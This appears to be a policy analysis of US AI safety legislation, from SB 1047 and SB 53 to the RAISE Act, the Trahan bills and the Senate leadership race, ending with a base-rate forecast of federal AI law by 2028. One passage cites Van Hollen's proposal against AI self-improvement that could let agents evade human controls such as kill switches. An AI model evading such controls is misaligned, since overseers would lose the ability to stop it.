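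The industry had weakened the bill before it passed. In August 2024, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The service workers' union SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

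Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". The objection is reasonable, since training cost is only a rough measure of danger. But he accepted a size threshold a year later when he signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. That law also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

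After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener built SB 53 around that idea. According to the think tank Brookings, the law mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as outcomes that could kill more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 was removed shortly before the final vote.

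Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union priority that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The unions had also supported a stricter safety bill than SB 53.

### New York: a bill rewritten at signing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept SB 1047's central idea that a developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Following a New York custom, she signed after legislative leaders promised to amend it the following year. The amended text borrows heavily from SB 53.

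| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
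| Largest penalty | 10% of a model's training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul cut the penalties by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. She kept the 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's usual one, and agreed to a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. California's reduction was about the same size, since SB 1047's first penalty would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power.

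Industry allies weakened both bills through the governors. They could not defeat either bill in the legislature, but each governor had a veto, and California's legislature has not overridden one since around 1980. The governors may also have had other reasons, since developers benefit from similar rules in two large states and Newsom's academic advisers recommended disclosure on its merits. But a wish for similar rules would not by itself have pushed both states toward the weaker version, and New York did not match its deadline to California's, though it could have.

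The investors wanted no state law at all, and they did not get that either. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and by the one-year test the middle won that decision. The investors won when SB 1047 was vetoed. They will also narrowly win on the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a little more than a year after Hochul signed it, because the old policy will still apply on the anniversary, as it did with stablecoins.

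Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI now urges other states to align on those elements and warns that any other state rules will bring chaos. In 2023, the company openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A developer's support for "state safety laws" therefore doesn't imply support for strict ones, because the existing laws require little beyond what the largest developers had already promised to do.

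### The House: from the June draft to the November revision

Trahan's attempt to trade state laws for federal rules divided House Democrats as soon as she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published their draft in June 2026. The party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected it the same day. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, the commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed overriding state laws.

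Gottheimer is one of the House's more business-friendly Democrats, so the opposition extended beyond the progressive wing. Some of it may also have been about who would write the party's bill, since the commission was preparing its own plan and had little reason to welcome a rival one. Lieu told reporters that the commission spoke only for itself, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, and promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year.

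The draft would displace more state law than its safety provisions suggested. The laws listed by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) include two from California that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the other, which would be displaced only in part, requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. Trahan's office defended displacing the data law as relief for startups and open-source developers, which the law covers regardless of size.

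Trahan then gave ground twice:

- In July, the FRONTIER Act limited the override to the catastrophic-risk matters that the federal rules would cover. A later release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.
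- On November 19, two weeks after the election, she revised the bill so that states could keep stronger laws.

In under six months, the bill went from overriding most state rules on AI development to overriding almost none that are stricter than the federal ones. Unions, civil liberties groups and safety groups pushed for this change, and the election made their objections harder to ignore, because the bill will have to go through Democratic committee chairs in the House.

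The revision makes Republican support harder to win. Republicans who supported a federal bill mainly wanted relief from state laws. Steve Scalise, for example, told Roll Call that preempting "bad local policies" was the important part and that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte. Without an override of state laws, the bill offers the investors nothing they want, and it has to attract Republicans who worry about catastrophic risk for its own sake.

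### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine objects that if current models already have some of the listed traits, the bill would ban products that people use every day. Supporters can answer that the ban has to cover earlier systems because waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. Both points are sound, so the bill's merit depends on how it defines the precursors.

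The bill has no realistic chance of becoming law while Trump is president, but it may matter more for its effect on other Democrats, who have taken up one piece of it. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), is a priority for the next Congress. In a November 19 letter, Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a moderate, asked the party's next Senate leader to "consider banning" it (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen proposed prohibiting self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches.

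These versions differ greatly. Any ban has to specify how much an existing model may help develop a new one, and Van Hollen's wording would permit a good deal of automated research as long as people could still shut the system down. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders still wants the whole pause. Even so, a progressive demand has a better chance if a moderate is willing to consider it.

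### The leadership contest and the select committee

Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership on November 12. PBS News' *Schumer and Van Hollen face off in secret vote* (2026) calls it the first contested race for Democratic leader in decades. Popli's *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026) reports that he made AI a main theme and promised mandatory safeguards, liability for harm, and changes to Senate procedure so that companies could not stall bills indefinitely.

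Van Hollen's plan borrowed from several factions. It called for independent evaluation of the leading developers, stronger export controls, scrutiny of how the industry finances itself, and a full Senate debate on Klobuchar's platform bill (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency that Congress closed in 1995.

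Schumer won on December 1 by 38 votes to 12. The result is a weak measure of how many Democrats want strict AI rules, because the senators were mostly deciding whether to keep Schumer. *Chuck Schumer Defeats Van Hollen to Stay Senate Dem Leader* (Nau, 2026) notes that Sanders and newly elected progressives backed the challenger, but so did Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former intelligence analyst who is not a progressive. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) quotes Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, whose statements cited the need for change and for a choice of leaders and did not mention AI.

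They also left open who will write the Senate's AI bill. Three proposals were in circulation:

- A select committee, meaning a temporary Senate panel on one subject. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one in September, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, and Hickenlooper repeated the idea in his letter.
- A joint committee of both chambers, which Van Hollen preferred.
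- The existing committees. Schumer's office told Newsweek that he had been working for months with the incoming chairs on an agenda ready for January.

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) presents this dispute as one about speed, and the sponsors argue that no single committee can keep up because AI touches all of them. The choice also determines who sets the agenda. A select committee on AI could take the subject away from the Commerce Committee, much as Brien McMahon's special committee took atomic energy from the Military Affairs Committee in 1945, but only if the Senate lets it send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper wrote that his would "complement" the other committees, which suggests a panel that holds hearings and leaves the drafting to others. If so, the dispute matters less than it seems, and Schumer's victory makes the existing chairs the most likely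 to write the bills.

Some advocates distrust Schumer on this subject. In 2023 he ran a series of private AI forums for senators, with technology executives among the guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed doors a consequential mistake. Culpepper's research on quiet politics supports their worry, since companies do best when few voters are watching. But the forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024 and no major AI statute, and public hearings would not have produced the votes to pass one. It is therefore hard to show that the industry gained more from the secrecy than from the Senate's usual inaction.

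### The money in the 2026 elections

The investors' network, Leading the Future, had a well-funded opponent this time in Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Some of the safety side's money was therefore not meant to elect Democrats.

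By Gage's count, the investors' side was outspent by $16.5 million, and the 11 politicians whom two of the populist funds targeted all lost. How strongly this suggests that the spending worked depends on how likely the 11 were to lose anyway. If each had a 70% chance of losing without the spending, and the races were independent, all 11 would have lost about 2% of the time. At 90% each, it would have happened about 31% of the time. But the national swing affected many of the races at once, which makes 11 losses more likely. Political funds also tend to pick opponents who are already in trouble. The record is therefore consistent with the spending having had a real effect or almost none.

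A better test would compare the swing in those 11 contests with the swing in similar contests where neither side spent on AI. Until someone does that, we can conclude from the totals only that the investors' money did not protect their side from losing. Those losses could still affect how members of Congress vote. Crypto money probably frightened more senators in 2025 than it had defeated in 2024, and members who saw the investors lose in 2026 have less to fear from voting against them.

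It is also unclear how much AI itself influenced the election results. The November exit poll grouped AI with data centers, so it doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, records candidates in both parties campaigning on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) finds that AI was rarely the headline issue. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A senator can conclude from this that doing nothing is unpopular, but not which guardrails voters want, since both Trahan's audits and Sanders's ban would count.

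### With and without Trump's signature

Any of these bills needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which Democrats will not have in either. To get his signature, Democrats might have to accept a weaker bill. In the state fights, Newsom and Hochul weakened bills by legislators from their own party, and Trump has far less reason to accommodate Democrats.

Democrats can do some things without him. The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, though Republicans could filibuster it, and the two chambers can agree to set up a joint committee. Committee chairs can also demand documents and issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the Commerce Department decided to license chips for China, how repeated renaming and staff losses have affected its testing center, and how the Pentagon's relations with frontier AI developers have affected its purchases.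 The firm also expects them to ask the companies how they test models before release and about gifts to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

Hearings cannot stop a model from being released, but they can bring out facts that the administration has kept to itself, such as the contents of its unpublished testing framework, and hold companies to their promises. WilmerHale advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A Democratic committee chair may question companies that signed the White House accord in September about the commitments they made in it.

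## Making and checking a forecast

From January, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote, and Trump will keep his veto. To turn facts like these into a probability, a forecaster needs to know how often each side has won such disputes before, and whether the pattern holds in newer disputes.

### Ten decisions in one table

Today's factions did not exist in 1933 or 1978, so the table names each side after its nearest modern equivalent. The populist side wanted to break up, limit or supervise companies. The industry side, which stands in for today's accelerationist investors, consists of the companies at the center of the dispute and the officials who sided with them. "Other" covers sides with no close equivalent, such as the atomic scientists. The table omits the 1954 law on private reactors, which industry won, because that law revised the 1946 act and including both would count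 one long dispute twice.

| Decision | Sides | Venue | Default outcome | Public attention | Winner after a year | Confidence in the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T breakup, 1982 | Populist v. hawks and industry | Justice Department | Trial continues | High | Populist | Low: Baxter was a free-market lawyer |
| ZTE penalties, 2018 | Hawks v. industry | Congress | Trump's deal stands | Moderate | Industry | High |
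| Ligado network, 2020 | Hawks v. industry | FCC | No network | Low | Industry | Medium: the network never launched |
| Atomic control, 1946 | Hawks v. other | Congress | Army keeps control | High | Other | High |
| Gas prices, 1978 | Populist v. industry | Congress | Controls on interstate gas only | High | Populist | Low: producers won later decontrol |
| Wind and solar credits, 2025 | Industry v. other | Congress, then Treasury | Credits last into the 2030s | Low | Other | Medium: older projects kept their credits |
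| Deposit insurance, 1933 | Populist v. industry | Congress | Depositors bear losses | Very high | Populist | High |
| Derivatives, 1998 | Populist v. industry | Congress | CFTC may write rules | Low | Industry | Medium: Born was a regulator with no faction behind her |
| Bank size, 2010 | Populist v. industry | Senate | Largest banks stay whole | High | Industry | High |
| Stablecoins, 2025 | Populist v. industry | Congress | State licenses only | Low to moderate | Industry | Medium: the law had not taken effect |

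A raw win rate would be misleading with so few cases. The hawks lost all four of their disputes, but that doesn't show they can never win. A common correction adds one win and one loss to each side's record, which makes the hawks' rate (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%.

| Side | Disputes it joined | Wins | Corrected rate | Rate after recoding two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist | 6 | 3 | 50% | 29% |
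| Hawks | 4 | 0 | 17% | 17% |
| Industry | 9 | 5 | 55% | 64% |

The last column changes the two least certain codings. AT&T counts as a win for free-market enforcers, which removes the case from the populists' record, and the gas dispute counts as a win for the producers because price controls ended on their schedule. These changes cut the populists' rate by almost half. Also recoding Ligado as a win for the Pentagon would raise the hawks' rate to 33% and return industry's to 55%.

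Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If industry's true win rate were one half, it would win at least five of nine disputes half the time. A side that wins one dispute in four on average would lose four in a row about 32% of the time, so even the hawks' record is weak evidence of a low win rate. The hawks also won something in each dispute they lost, usually a limit on government purchases or a say in how a program runs.

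### What ordinary disputes look like

The default outcome lasted in only two of the ten disputes, those over ZTE and bank size. That share probably understates how often the default lasts, because all ten disputes are famous. Disputes become famous when something happens, and few people write about a bill that died in committee.

The best check is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008), which was designed to avoid this problem. The researchers sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active organizations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the rates Medicaid pays for clinical social workers' services in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed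 each issue for about four years.

Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. Even popular proposals could fail. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal of an old 3% telephone tax, nobody organized against it, and the House passed the bill with two dissenting votes. But the Senate ran out of time, the budget surplus disappeared, and the repeal failed.

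Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying spending or campaign contributions, won between 45% and 56% of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this partly by competition, since a strong push for change brings out strong opponents, and partly by the mix of rich and poor groups on most sides. Wealth seemed to matter more in the rare contests where one side was far richer. When that side was defending existing policy, it kept the policy in place in six of seven disputes. The Cato Institute's review of the book adds that money still helps groups take part in policy disputes, and that poor people's concerns seldom reach Congress.

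The president affected policy outcomes much more than money did. With other factors held at typical values, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. People seeking change succeeded 24% of the time when the administration was not defending existing policy, and 6% of the time when it was.

The famous cases fit that finding. Eight of them went through Congress, and the president's side won seven. The exception was deposit insurance.

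The study has limits for forecasting AI policy because it undercounts disputes entirely inside agencies or courts, such as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and its data are more than twenty years old. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the winners are still winning, but their abstract gives no results.

### A rule and its conditions

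The table and the larger study together suggest this rule:

1. If one official or agency can complete the decision alone and has taken a side, expect that side to win.
2. Otherwise, expect the default outcome.
3. Expect a change instead only if it is already in a bill that the agenda setters want to pass, and if everyone who could remove it or block the bill would rather accept it than lose the bill.

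The rule fits all ten cases, but this is weak evidence because its conditions come from those cases. It includes the word "complete" because Brooksley Born could begin a regulation on derivatives but not finish it. It leaves out public attention because Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no connection between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed. Public attention still affects who wins, because it makes some officials more afraid to accept a clause.

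The rule does not include factions either, but a forecaster needs to consider them to apply it. Factions help predict which side an official will take under the first condition and what each person with a veto will accept under the third.

### Testing the rule on AI decisions

The table compares the rule with two simpler ones, that the investors always win and that nothing changes. The investors' position on chips is Sacks's, and their support for mergers and light remedies is an assumption.

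| Decision | What the rule implied | Rule | Investors always win | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-law suspension in the tax bill, 2025 | Suspension passes | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Override of state laws in the defense bill, 2025 | State laws stay | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Order against state laws, Dec. 2025 | State laws stay, since an order cannot repeal them | Right | Wrong | Right |
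| GAIN AI Act on chip exports, 2025 | No new limit | Right | Right | Right |
| H200 sales, Dec. 2025 | Licenses granted | Right | Right | Wrong |
| HPE's purchase of Juniper, 2025 | Merger goes ahead | Right | Right | Right |
| Google search remedies, 2025 | Google keeps Chrome | Right | Right | Right |
| Testing order, May–June 2026 | Voluntary framework | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pentagon's label on Anthropic, 2026 | Claude excluded from military work | Right | No clear position | Wrong |
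| Total | | 8 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

The score overstates the rule's accuracy because the rule's conditions were chosen after most of these results were known. Only three of the nine decisions had clearly passed their one-year mark by December 5, so the entries for the other six are provisional.

A forecast of "nothing changes" is the harder test for the rule. The rule beat it only where one person could act, as Trump did on chips and testing and Hegseth did on Anthropic. On May 20 the rule would also have predicted a signing the next day, and a forecaster using it would have been wrong about the date for twelve days but right about the kind of policy.

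The rule failed on the tax bill because the third condition seemed to hold while Cruz had a deal with Marsha Blackburn. But a simple majority could strike the suspension without endangering the bill, and Blackburn was only one of the senators who could help do that. A forecaster should have asked how many senators would vote to keep it.

The rule "investors always win" was right only on chips and antitrust, where investors are divided or their position is assumed. It was wrong every time on state laws and testing, the two subjects on which they have taken clear public positions.

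Two decisions offer a fairer test because they are still open. Faisal reports that leaders expected to release the defense bill this week with the ban on Blackwell chip sales to China included. Under the rule, the ban should become law unless Trump commits to opposing it, and a reasonable forecast is a 75% chance that it does become law. Powerful figures in both parties oppose the antitrust exemption that would let developers slow down together, so the chance that this bill enacts the part on joint delays is about 10%.

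### Will a federal law bind frontier AI developers by the end of 2028?

The forecast needs an exact question. This one is whether, on December 31, 2028, a federal statute will be in force that gives frontier AI developers at least one enforceable safety duty, such as testing, an outside audit or incident reporting. Executive orders, purchasing terms and export controls do not count.

The companies could therefore still be under federal control if the answer is "no." According to LawAI, a legal research group, the administration used export powers on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 model. This required no new law, and in practice it forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

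Nobody can enact the statute alone, so under the rule the forecast starts from the default that state laws and voluntary testing continue. Four things would have to happen for that default to change.

**This forecast gives a 60% chance that the House and 60 senators accept a text.** The evidence in September suggested that they would not. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found none with a critical mass of support. Thune did not know whether his bill with Amy Klobuchar would get "any traction". McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported more willingness to regulate but warned that the process might be slow.

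The election has improved the odds of a federal standard, because Democrats will need only four Republican senators. Josh Hawley is an obvious candidate, since he and Richard Blumenthal already have a bill that would put testing in the Energy Department. Smith also thinks the new Congress could produce a standard.

The election has also changed who sets the agenda. Maria Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. According to Roll Call, she was not part of the Thune-Klobuchar talks in September, and she opposes displacing state laws with a weak federal standard. She wants independent testing. A Cantwell bill would be stricter than Thune's and less likely to win the support of the four Republicans. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over state laws could block a needed federal bill, and the change of chair makes that more likely.

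**The chance of passage, on a must-pass bill or after a crisis, is 60%.** A text that 60 senators would accept can still fail for lack of time, as the telephone tax repeal did. Schumer and Jeffries can schedule votes, which helps. Congress has also passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and two more are due before the end of 2028. But leaders kept AI clauses out of the 2025 defense bill to protect its passage, and Democratic leaders could do the same.

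I estimate a 50% chance that Trump would sign a bill or Congress would override his veto. On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance to pass modest rules.

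The estimate is still even odds because it assumes that the first two steps have happened. Trump would find it easier to sign a bill that had won several Republican votes, perhaps as part of a defense bill. He also wants a national standard that limits the states, so Democrats have something to offer him.

The chance that the duties apply by December 31, 2028 is 60%. The stablecoin law takes effect eighteen months after Trump signed it, and banks had five years to comply with the Volcker rule. A testing law signed with the defense bill in December 2027 could be in force a year later if Congress set a short deadline, but one signed in December 2028 almost certainly could not take effect in time.

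Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 11%. The range for each step reflects how much well-informed people might reasonably disagree.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High | Forecast if only this step moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that both chambers accept | 45% | 60% | 70% | 8% to 13% |
| Passage | 45% | 60% | 75% | 8% to 14% |
| Signature or override | 30% | 50% | 65% | 6% to 14% |
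| Duties apply in time | 40% | 60% | 80% | 7% to 14% |
| All four | 2% | 11% | 27% | |

The forecast depends most on whether Trump would sign. If he were certain to, it would double to 22%, while certainty about any other step would raise it only to 18%. Timing, which is easy to overlook, matters second most. A qualifying law has an 18% chance of being signed by the end of 2028, whenever it takes effect.

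The steps are correlated. If Trump endorsed a particular bill in 2027, he would probably sign it, and more Republicans would accept the text. Raising the first step to 80% and the third to 85% gives an overall probability of 24%. For the same reason, the extremes of the 2% to 27% range are more likely than they would be if the four errors were independent.

An accident could change all four probabilities at once. Suppose an AI system was still harming people when Congress voted, just as banks were still failing when it voted in 1933. Reasonable values might then be 80%, 90%, 75% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. If the chance of such an accident is one in ten, an overall forecast of 11% implies a forecast of about 7% without one.

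The lobbying study can be used as an outside check. The administration defended existing policy on 18 of the 98 issues, and significant change followed on one of them. With the same correction as before, that is 2 in 20, or 10%. AI is far more prominent than most of those issues and the next Democratic majorities are large, but Congress would also have to finish early enough for the duties to apply.

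If the answer is "no", neither main faction gets all it wants. The populists would keep their state laws but not get a federal one. The investors would avoid federal duties but still have to deal with fifty legislatures.

### Comparison with published forecasts

No published forecast covers exactly the same question. The closest is Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, on a site where people bet with play money. In December 2025 its probability of a national law imposing safety requirements before 2029 was 69%. That figure deserves almost no weight, because only four people had traded and the probability for the following year's deadline was lower, at 66%, although a later deadline cannot be less likely to be met.

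Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) refers to a question on another forecasting site that drew more forecasters. In August 2025, forecasters there put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029 at about 35%. That question also counts regulations and executive orders, which Trump could issue without Congress, so the chance of a statute could be much lower.

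Other forecasts ask about stronger powers or shorter periods:

- Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave 10% to a formal federal veto over the release of frontier models before 2028.
- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* stood at 24% in March 2026. Congress had passed no such law by December 5.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave 26% in May to a new safety requirement on private developers during 2026. Trump's June order was voluntary for developers and would not seem to qualify.

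All of these figures predate the midterms, and most predate the September warnings. A forecaster who thinks 11% is too low could reasonably argue that the older figures would be higher now.

Checking the forecast later requires a score. The usual method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If no law is in force, a forecast of 11% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 69% scores 0.48. If a law is in force, they score 0.79 and 0.10. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the two defense bill forecasts are worth recording too.

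### Common errors

| Error | How it shows in a forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting an announcement as an outcome | The evidence is a speech or a ceremony, and nobody can name the duty that now applies | Executives were already flying to the May signing that Trump cancelled |
| Treating the AI companies as one faction | The forecast refers to what "the industry" wants | Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing the network that OpenAI's president helps to fund |
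| Naming the winner too early | The winner has no one-year date beside it | The Senate passed the ZTE penalties, and negotiators removed them a month later |
| Relying on people who have left office | The names no longer match the posts | Slater, Wiles and Cairncross all left during 2026 |

A person can keep influence after losing a post. Sacks still had access to Trump, as his call about the testing order showed, whereas Slater lost her control over merger cases the day she left. A forecaster should ask whether the person's influence came from the office or from the president's trust.

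Many lists of officials will be out of date on January 3, when the new Congress begins. Cruz and Tim Scott will lose their committee chairs that day, so the Senate's terms on state AI laws and chip exports will depend on different people. Any forecast that assumes Cruz controls the Commerce Committee's text needs revising before then. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted in 2025 to keep the suspension of state AI laws, is retiring.
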